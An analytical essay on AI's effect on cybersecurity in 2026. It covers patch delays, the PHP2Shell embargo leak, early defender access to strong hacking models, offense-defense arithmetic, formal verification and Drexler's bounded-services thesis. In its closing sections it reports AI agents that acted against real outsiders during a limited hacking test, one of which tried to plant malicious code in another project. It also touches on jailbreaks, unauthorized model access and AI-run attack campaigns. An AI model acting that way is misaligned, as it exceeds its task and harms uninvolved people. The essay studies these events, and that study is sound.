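The earlier attack increases the fast group's exposure about eightfold and the slow group's by only 30%, because the slow group was already exposed for much longer. But the fast group still has less than a quarter of the slow group's exposure, so installing fixes quickly still helps against zero-day attacks. These figures are illustrative. In reality, some owners patch within hours and others never do, so the share of vulnerable machines usually falls quickly at first and then levels off.

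### When a rumour is enough

Open-source maintainers often discuss a fix in public before they release it, which gives attackers time to act before users can install it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor and core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described such a case in August 2026. He had published a proposed fix for a flaw that could expose private files on servers using cohttp, an OCaml web library. Within about ten minutes, his own website received requests that attempted the same kind of attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that automated systems were monitoring public code.

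The ten-minute timing could be a coincidence, because this kind of flaw is old and common, and scanners try it on websites all the time. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. He gave AI agents a vague description of the flaw and asked them to find it. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as writing that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available".

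This was one fairly simple flaw, and the person running the test knew the code and could recognise a correct answer. Still, anyone who hears a rumour of a flaw knows that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Finders and maintainers normally agree to keep quiet until the patch is ready, which is called an *embargo*. Willison thinks that agents this fast make open-source projects' existing embargo practices unworkable. Projects could prepare their fixes in private, but fewer people would then review them, and review is more important for machine-written patches because they have a high error rate.

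### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two months later, a much larger embargo failed. It covered two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif and at OpenAI had found the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, which could let someone without an account run code on a web server. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News reports that disclosure was planned for October 22, but details leaked on October 20 and PHP released its patches the next day.

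| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Earliest attempt that Amazon found |
| October 20 | Details leak |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Earliest of several exploit demonstrations that Amazon found |
| 10:13 | The security company CrowdSec releases a firewall rule |
| 13:34 | Public records of the flaws appear |
| 14:00 | PHP releases its patches |

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoy servers to attract attackers. CJ Moses reported on the company's security blog that one of them received an exploitation attempt on October 17, three days before the leak. It came through an anonymising service, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned about the flaws. Somebody inside the embargo may have talked, or the sender may have found the flaws independently. Amazon saw further attempts from various sources in the hours before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a longer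 passage from the post, which adds that it was unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

The same decoys had also detected early attempts in 2025, on a flaw in Citrix software that had not yet been disclosed, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. The PHP attempts were unusual because so many people tried and so few succeeded. On October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

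The public exploits failed on default PHP installations. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses sending exploit requests in five days. The known methods needed several requests to the same server, but half of the addresses sent only one, and just 24 sent ten or more to any single sensor. Trail of Bits had a better exploit but hadn't released it. Its chief executive described it as "production-grade", according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to be easy to exploit.

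On October 25, the security company Dream found traces of what looked like a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated environment, according to a passage that Tsai quotes. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls and says that the exploits hit targets in four countries. The patch had been available to the owners for at most four days. Early reports of break-ins need some caution, though, because Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and withdrew the claim two days later.

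Attackers moved before the patch, but most couldn't exploit the flaws just by knowing about them. Writing a reliable exploit was difficult, which gave owners several extra days that they couldn't have counted on. A simpler flaw, such as Madhavapeddy's, would have given them almost no extra time.

### Who can't install a patch in time

Some machines have no patch to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix for these flaws. About three in four PHP services that reveal their version run one of these, according to Cran (2026) in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*. The true share without a fix may be lower, because careful administrators often hide the version number and some Linux distributors repair old versions themselves. PHP also runs inside devices whose owners may not know it is there, such as the 12-year-old home routers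 and network storage boxes that security analyst Adrian Sanabria mentions. Their manufacturers may have stopped supporting them long ago.

Hospitals may be unable to install a patch they already have. The manufacturer may have to approve changes to a scanner's software, and staff can't restart a machine that a patient depends on. Long delays, like the 491-day average that the deputy US health secretary cited, therefore aren't necessarily due to carelessness.

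For some firms, neglecting security can be a reasonable business decision, at least for a while. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, a second check besides the password. A firm without a written policy may still have automatic updates switched on, so the first figure probably somewhat understates how many firms patch promptly. Many trailing-edge firms escaped attack because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them.

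Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each attack cheaper. Suppose a break-in at a small firm would bring a criminal $20,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, a rational criminal leaves the firm alone. If an agent can make the attempt for $50, the firm becomes a good target, even though its defences have not changed. The PaperCut campaign fits this argument, since many of its victims were in education, a sector with little money to steal.

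The usual reply is that AI helps defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in 2019 that when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first, but the defender may eventually gain more, because a given system has a limited number of flaws and enough work could find them all. Murphy and Stone object that this helps only defenders who invest, and many firms spend more on security only after a damaging attack. They also think that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because exploits will arrive sooner. That is hard to dispute after 2026. Their forecast of many more attacks is harder to check because there are no good counts of victims.

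### Protection that doesn't wait for a patch

A firewall can sometimes block an attack on a program that nobody has repaired yet. CrowdSec used the leaked details to write a rule that blocks the PHP attacks before they reach the flawed code. It released the rule 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its patches, and the rule blocked its first request 24 minutes later. By the time the public records appeared, the rule had blocked requests from 17 addresses.

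CrowdSec has a stake in these numbers, and most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. Still, the numbers show that a filter can be ready sooner than a patch, which has to repair the program without breaking it. But filters recognise only known patterns, and an attacker may find a variation that gets through. When someone suggested changing settings as a stopgap for PHP, Gina Peter Banyard, one of its core developers, replied that only an upgrade would be enough.

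Separating networks helps protect machines that nobody can patch. Sanabria considers old devices containing PHP low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. Separation can also limit the damage after a break-in, because an agent that controls a print server still has to find a route to the patient database. But firewalls also run software that needs patches, and if Corvin's account is right, they were the machines that attackers took over in October.

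Automatic and centralised updates shorten the patch gap. The hosting company DreamHost announced by October 22 that it had applied PHP's patches across its whole network, according to Tsai, so its customers didn't have to do anything. For them, *h* in the formula was about a day or less. Even after an update, the old program keeps running until it is restarted. Automatic updates also carry a risk, because a system that installs every new version immediately could install a malicious one just as quickly. Amazon has linked a North Korean group to attacks on popular code libraries, Moses reports.

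Owners who can't patch or filter in time can disconnect the machine. Many websites went into maintenance mode on October 21, and Constantin reports that banks in Japan went offline. A bank may decide that a few hours without its website would do less harm than a break-in, but a hospital often can't disconnect systems its patients need.

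## Did giving defenders the strongest models first protect anyone?

Firewalls, fast updates and separated networks all work better if defenders learn of a flaw before attackers do. From April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to provide this head start by giving selected defenders their most capable hacking models, or fuller use of them, before anyone else. The policy probably protected users of software such as Firefox, whose makers fix their own code and deliver updates automatically. It probably did much less for users of other software, because maintainers had fixed few of the flaws by the time attackers could get similar models.

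### Who got access

On April 7, Anthropic named 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Participants could use it to search their own and open-source code, examine compiled programs, and test whether their systems could withstand a break-in. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

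In early June Anthropic expanded the group to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, got full access only around June 10, two months after the private partners, and still had no clear guidance from the White House on the model.

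OpenAI gave many more people access. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security version of its previous model, to thousands of developers, according to Neowin. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' identities and then relaxes the safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 provides the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live website. On May 7, OpenAI began offering a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI says this version mainly refuses less and isn't much more skilled.

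At first, then, Anthropic withheld the whole model, while OpenAI withheld some of its answers. In June Anthropic started doing the latter too.

### Sixteen days or seven months

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around April 23, 16 days after Glasswing began. Summarising AISI's tests on April 30, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos, but generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks, which would have been a long lead if a competitor hadn't made a similar jump within weeks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026)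 also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

But a criminal who signed up for GPT-5.5 got the version that refuses to write exploits. The same was true of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only Glasswing partners could use for security work. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that outside testers, who could earn rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible.

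Safeguards don't protect an open-weight model for long, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. In July AISI estimated that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Barry estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counted from April, these estimates implied that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's test networks, fits that forecast. AISI reports that its developer published the weights in November, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

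| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of roughly this skill | Time since Glasswing began |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | – |
| About April 23 | Anyone, with safeguards (GPT-5.5) | 16 days |
| June 9 | Anyone, with safeguards (Fable 5) | 9 weeks |
| November | Anyone, with removable safeguards (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 7 months |

Defenders therefore had sole access to a model this skilled for about two weeks, and sole access to one without strict safeguards for about seven months. For most criminals, the longer figure is probably the more relevant one. It holds only if the safeguards worked, no hostile government had a similar model of its own, and nobody stole access. The last condition may not have been met. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, drawing on reporting by Fortune, describes a group that got into Mythos without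 permission and kept using it, though apparently not for attacks.

Defenders also lost part of their head start. In mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily identify them, so it cut off everyone, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the company began restoring Mythos to selected organisations around June 27, after the government gave permission.

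### Three shares that multiply

A head start removes a flaw from the attackers' supply only if defenders find that same flaw, somebody fixes it, and users install the fix. Suppose attackers would eventually find 1,000 flaws. Defenders find half of them first, which is 500. Maintainers fix 12% of those, or 60, and half of the affected machines get each fix. That is equivalent to removing 30 flaws completely, or 3% of the supply:

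0.50 × 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.03

The 12% is roughly the share of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects that had a known patch by November. The other two shares are only guesses, but they let the reader see where an improvement would help most.

| Case | Found | Fixed | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 12% | 50% | 3% |
| Defenders find every flaw | 100% | 12% | 50% | 6% |
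| Every user installs every fix | 50% | 12% | 100% | 6% |
| Maintainers fix everything reported | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| A company repairs software on its own servers | 50% | 90% | 100% | 45% |

Doubling any share doubles the result, but the shares for finding and installing can at most double, while the share for fixing could grow more than eightfold. A model that finds every flaw would therefore protect fewer people than a weaker model whose patches maintainers could accept quickly. The last row shows why early access may have been very useful to a company like Cloudflare even if it did little for a volunteer project's users.

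Publishing the 60 patches in this example also helps attackers, who can read them to learn what to attack while half of the machines still lack each patch. If attackers would have found those flaws anyway, publication only saves them time. Otherwise, it leaves owners who don't install the patch worse off than before.

Installation time makes the calculation even less favourable. Most organisations take weeks to install a fix, so 16 days was too short to protect much beyond software that updates itself. Seven months was long enough to install fixes, but by then the main limit was patches that had not been written.

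### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The guess that defenders find half of what attackers would find may be far too generous. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that a large program can contain so many flaws that two groups searching it rarely find the same one. If so, fixing the flaws defenders find hardly reduces the attackers' supply, and publishing the fixes may even add to it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes a RAND study as the most sophisticated on the question up to then, and says it supported Rescorla's claim about rediscovery but wasn't conclusive.

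In an older model of the zero-day market, attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software, according to Katie Moussouris, who helped develop the model and is cited in Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. If the overlap in the example above were 9% instead of 50%, defenders would remove about 0.5% of the attackers' supply, and if it were 0.8%, they would remove about 0.05%, or one flaw in 2,000.

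Those figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the same model, concluded that paying for better search tools would reduce attackers' stock of zero-days more efficiently than paying for individual flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by people with different habits, and they showed that more overlap would favour the defender. Attackers and defenders who use similar models to search the same file may well find the same flaws.

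Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how often separate searches find the same flaws. Others had already reported or patched some of the flaws Anthropic found. But AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl shortly after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none, so even strong tools can miss what another tool finds. The overlap is probably higher now than 0.8%, but nobody seems to have measured it for current models, and the value of giving defenders early access depends on it.

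### When more searching helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model describes what happens when both sides get better at searching. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. Whatever the defender finds is no longer usable, so the attacker can expect to have this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If an attacker and a defender each independently find 20 out of 100 flaws, the attacker has on average 20 × 0.8 = 16 that the defender missed. If a better tool lets both find 50, that number rises to 25, so the tool has helped the attacker. It falls back to 16 if both find 80, and to zero if both find all 100. At first the two sides find mostly different flaws, so most of the attacker's extra discoveries are ones the defender has missed. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker.

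In the model, the defender repairs every flaw as soon as it is found. If users are protected against only a share *q* of the flaws the defender finds, *D* in the formula becomes *qD*. If 12% of those flaws are fixed and half of the fixes are installed, *q* is 6%.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attacker's usable flaws if all repairs work | Attacker's usable flaws if *q* is 6% |
|---|---|---|
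| 20 | 16 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 48.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 76.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 94 |

In the right-hand column, the attacker's total never starts to fall. When both sides find equal numbers of flaws, that total peaks once each side has found *N*/(2*q*), which is less than the *N* available only if *q* is above one half. Better search tools that both sides share therefore start to favour defence only if defenders protect users against more than half of the flaws they find.

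The same formula shows how much a head start helps. Suppose the defender has a strong model and finds 80 flaws, while the attacker has a weaker one and finds 20. If every repair works, the attacker is left with four usable flaws, compared with 16 if the defender also finds only 20. If *q* is 6%, the attacker is left with 19.0 instead of 19.8, so the head start makes little difference.

All of this concerns software flaws, but attackers also use stolen passwords, deception and badly configured systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) covers this wider range. It collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and examines how AI would change each. It lists 44 expected effects but gives no single answer about which side gains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds in its summary of the work,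 *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, that defenders can take several actions to improve their odds. That fits the calculations above, where the outcome depends much more on what defenders do with a discovery than on who makes it first.

### What happened to the counts

The number of published flaws rose sharply after April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted flaws reported by 21 well-known software makers and projects, leaving out less reliable sources. In June 2026, those 21 published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in the busiest month before the Mythos announcement. Microsoft fixed a record 206 flaws in its June update and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop. Large companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so much of this rise probably reflects fixes as well as discoveries.

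It is unclear how much early access contributed to the jump in published flaws. At least seven of Epoch's 21 organisations were Glasswing launch partners or belonged to one, but all of them could also use GPT-5.5 from late April. Epoch notes that AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that part of the jump may come from more interest in looking for them. Counts of published flaws also don't measure how many users installed the fixes.

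Attacks are a more direct measure of whether defenders were protected. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck first identified as exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. The timing data is mixed for defenders. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%, but the median time from publication to known exploitation also shortened, from 120 days to 80.

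Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that giving defenders stronger models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. He also concluded that AI bug-finding had had a real but modest effect so far, and that the evidence did not yet justify the excitement about it.

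His data are consistent with early access having protected people, but can't confirm it. Glasswing was running for only the last 12 weeks of the period, and evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw does. The 1.3% also doesn't separate unexploited flaws that attackers would have used if nobody had fixed them from those no attacker would have bothered with, and only the first kind counts as protection.

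A better test would compare the number of attacks between April and June on software from the 50 or so organisations that had access in April with the number on software from those that joined in June. It would still be imperfect, because Anthropic picked the first group for its importance, and important software attracts more attackers.

### Proving that a flaw can't exist

Defenders who find flaws one at a time depend on luck, since they have to find the same ones as the attackers. *Formal verification* avoids this problem. Someone states a property that the program should have and proves mathematically that it holds for every input the statement covers. Language models are well suited to writing these proofs because a separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the writer.

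For the image library from the first section, a useful property to prove would be that no file up to a certain size can make it read or write memory it shouldn't. A proof would cover every such file, including those that trigger flaws nobody has found, while a fuzzer can try billions of files and still miss one that triggers a flaw. For this kind of flaw, and within the limits of the proof, the first share in the calculation rises to 100%.

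Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with a partner called Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first, because a false property can't be proved.

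This repair is more lasting than a patch for one flaw, but it has clear limits. One of the proofs covers only test programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size. Proving that a program never misuses memory wouldn't have exposed the flaw in Lunary, where the code didn't check who owned a project. Maintainers must update the proof as the code changes, and users still have to install the verified version.

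### When the flaw is in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Maintainers can't fix these weaknesses with a patch because they are in the underlying mathematics. The newer US post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and aren't affected. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

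Anthropic had handled an earlier case differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Mythos Preview had helped find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use, so there was little reason for secrecy, though there evidently was one in December.

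The December case is the clearest example of defenders getting a warning before attackers are known to have the same ability. Unusually, the replacement already exists, but installing it is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, with the critical ones done sooner. Even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong expect to need months, so a hospital with old equipment will presumably need much longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it won't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

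A warning helps attackers too, as the PHP leak did. Attackers now know there is something to find and that they can ignore the post-quantum standards. The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, that other laboratories could make the same discoveries, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries. Nobody outside the companies can judge how much time the warning gave defenders, because the companies aren't publishing the dates of their discoveries.

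The public warnings were also confusing. On December 2, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies explained where the findings came from.

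### Who decides who counts as a defender

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that two companies, together with the officials they talk to, increasingly control what is known about these flaws. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the software's maintainers know what is wrong with it, but here most organisations that have to replace their cryptography don't know which part is weak, so they can't tell what to replace first. The companies' best defence is that these organisations know which standards are safe, and that naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look.

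Access to the models raises similar complaints. A private company chose who could use the strongest one to search software for bugs, and it gave access to a large bank before it gave access to CISA. Stenberg, at curl, never got his own access. In June, a government order took the newest models away from defenders in every country, so government control isn't obviously safer for the people who depend on access.

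Anthropic's main reply is that the alternative was worse. It expected such abilities to spread soon to people who wouldn't use them safely, and it didn't yet have safeguards good enough for a public release. In April it also acknowledged that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be better suited to run the work in the long term. In October it instead expanded its own Cyber Verification Program, where security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI likewise expects to admit more people as it gets better at checking who they are and what they are authorised to test.

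Wider access would address the complaint about fairness, but it wouldn't do much to increase the share of flaws that get fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to recognise this. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), both signed an open letter in August with more than 100 other organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The signatories asked businesses and governments to make cyberdefence "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix the weaknesses already in their software.

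## Does this case show bounded AI services arriving before autonomous agents?

Giving defenders a head start makes sense only if AI can do useful protective work before the most dangerous forms of AI arrive. Eric Drexler, an engineer and nanotechnology pioneer, argued that events would happen in that order in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the writing on advanced AI at the time imagined a single machine with general abilities and broad goals of its own, but Drexler thought AI research was heading in a different direction.

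### Services first

Drexler starts from the way companies already used AI. A *service* does a particular job, such as translating a document, and delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A very good translation service may need to know a lot about chemistry, history and psychology, but this knowledge gives it no reason to do anything except translate.

Drexler then applies his argument to AI research, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training methods and testing systems. If AI can eventually do every task that people do, it can do these too, and one of the available services will be developing new ones. Together, these services could cover almost any job, so nobody would need a single self-improving agent to get general abilities. Drexler argues that such an agent would be harder to build and add little. He doesn't rule it out, and he expects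 that advanced services would make it easier to build, but by then people could also use those services to contain it.

Defenders could therefore prepare in advance. AI systems would play both attackers and defenders in design exercises, and people would install the protections that withstood the attacks. Drexler called this preparation "unopposed" because the hostile agent wouldn't exist yet. On hacking, he pointed out that practical operating systems with mathematical proofs of security, such as seL4, already existed.

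In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT existed, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent.

### Why a service might not stay one

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises a stricter version of the idea of bounded AI services. A *tool AI*, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011, only gives information and leaves every action to people, as a map application suggests a route. Branwen argues that as the AI gets faster, the person who approves its actions becomes the slow step, and competitors who remove that person will win. Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can run experiments, use other programs and choose what to examine next. Finally, an agent can always decline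 to act, so Branwen expects it never to do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

The early bug-finders support the second objection, since GPT-4 Turbo did much better on Meta's tests once Google's researchers let it reason and run the program. But Branwen's proviso also matters, because Theori's highly agentic contest system lost points by submitting doubtful patches it could have held back.

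Branwen's argument is a weaker objection to Drexler's view than to Karnofsky's, because Drexler's services can take actions. Drexler counts an agent with a limited task as one kind of service.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system was built. He disagreed with Drexler about whether the services would stay limited. Ngo saw a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

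Some tasks are hard to divide into separate services. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, which would be hard to split between a reading service and a writing service. Many jobs also draw on the same mental abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all. And if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one.

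Drexler agreed with Ngo that this last possibility was dangerous, but his report gives reasons to think it less likely. Speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as how to react in the next second, while strategy depends more on quality. People can also choose among the plans an AI suggests, and leaders rarely want to give up their authority.

### What the case confirms

Applied to cybersecurity, Drexler's argument implies that systems with limited tasks should find and repair flaws well before anyone faces an agent with broad goals. It also implies that developers would build these systems from specialised parts and that defenders could use them to prepare.

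DARPA's finalists fit the first prediction well. Each system examined a set of programs within a budget and a deadline, then stopped. It needed no wider goal to find and patch flaws.

The contest also gave a small example of AI helping to build a new service. According to *SoK*, AI wrote more than 90% of the code of FuzzingBrain, which came fourth. Combining many specialised parts was harder, as Ngo had warned. Shellphish's system coordinated 53 components and covered the widest range of techniques, but it finished fifth. In *SoK*'s assessment, its complexity made it less reliable.

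Drexler's interest in proofs has held up too. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay published by January 2026, he expected AI to write programs together with proofs that a computer can check. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries came in October 2026. His 2019 report called such guarantees "unhackable", which overlooks the limits of what a proof covers.

The prediction about preparation did worse, because defenders were preparing against people who could use the same services. By the time of DARPA's final in August 2025, a criminal had used a coding agent to extort money from victims. Drexler did warn that services would help criminals, but his plan for unopposed preparation concerns a later threat from hostile agents, and defenders had to deal with the criminals first.

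### The general model inside the service

Most components of the finalists' systems were specialised, but most of the language models in them were general-purpose. Two teams adapted open models to the contest, and only one used its versions in the final. The other teams wrote prompts for general commercial models, which was cheaper and more predictable.

*SoK* also compared a repair agent designed for security with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming tool. Both used the same Claude model and received the same crashing inputs.

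| | Agent designed for security | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly patched, out of 63 | 31 | 33 |
| Patches that passed automatic checks but were wrong | 26 of 57 | 20 of 53 |
| Cost of using the model | $222 | $120 |

These differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the security agent had a minimal design. Still, specialising brought no visible advantage. But the finalists' larger systems patched 16 flaws that these agents couldn't, so surrounding a general model with other tools helped, as Drexler would expect.

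By 2026, the best-known bug-finder was a general-purpose model. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in security as "a direct result" of its broader capability in coding and independent work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company hadn't trained the model on security tasks. This is close to what Ngo expected. Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw all require understanding how the software works, so a model that learns to understand software gets better at all three.

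Drexler can answer with his example of a translator, which has broad knowledge without broad goals. Likewise, a general model that scans curl for flaws is still doing a limited job. That seems right, but a company that releases a general model to help defenders repair code also gives people the ability to attack it. A system that only knew how to repair code would avoid this problem. Cheng and colleagues write that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access.

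AI services are now limited mostly by who may use them and which requests their safeguards allow, and no longer mainly by what the systems can do. These limits are easier to lose than limits on capability, whether through stolen access or open models.

### Services hired for attack

The systems that attackers use seem better described as services for carrying out attacks. Most are not the unified agents that Drexler had in mind, which would pursue open-ended goals indefinitely and might rewrite themselves. In most documented attacks, a person chose the goal and the agents worked towards it. The same was true in testing, where AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks when "explicitly directed" to do so and given access to a network.

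The early division of labour between humans and AI matches Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy. The operators of GTG-1002, the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign, left the technical steps to Claude but decided whom to attack and what to take.

Branwen's economic argument helps explain why this arrangement didn't last everywhere. People accounted for so little of the working time in that campaign that removing them would hardly have sped up an individual attack. But if each break-in takes two minutes of a person's time, one person can approve at most 30 an hour. The agents in the PaperCut campaign got into 78 organisations in their first hour, and anyone who wants to attack on that scale has to stop approving each break-in.

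The pressure to reduce human checking may be even greater for defenders, because people do more of the work. If human checking and release take 90% of the total time, an infinitely fast AI would make the whole process only 11% faster (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Any further gain would require less human checking. The main obstacle so far is that so many machine-written patches are wrong.

A few cases come closer to the agents Drexler described. Google's exploit_agent ran continuously and seemed to need no approval, but it repeated one kind of job, as a translation service does. AISI's tests of July 2026 are harder to reconcile with his view, because the agents were given the limited task of solving a hacking exercise, yet in some runs they acted against real outsiders.

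*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that limited tasks don't give rise to the aims that safety researchers fear most, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, which would help with almost any goal. The test agents weren't seeking power in general, but one did try to get malicious code into somebody else's project to achieve a small goal. Drexler could fairly reply that only the agents' goal was limited, since they had internet access, and that his 2019 report also recommends restricting a system's resources and information. But this means that a modest goal won't keep an agent within bounds unless somebody enforces the other limits.

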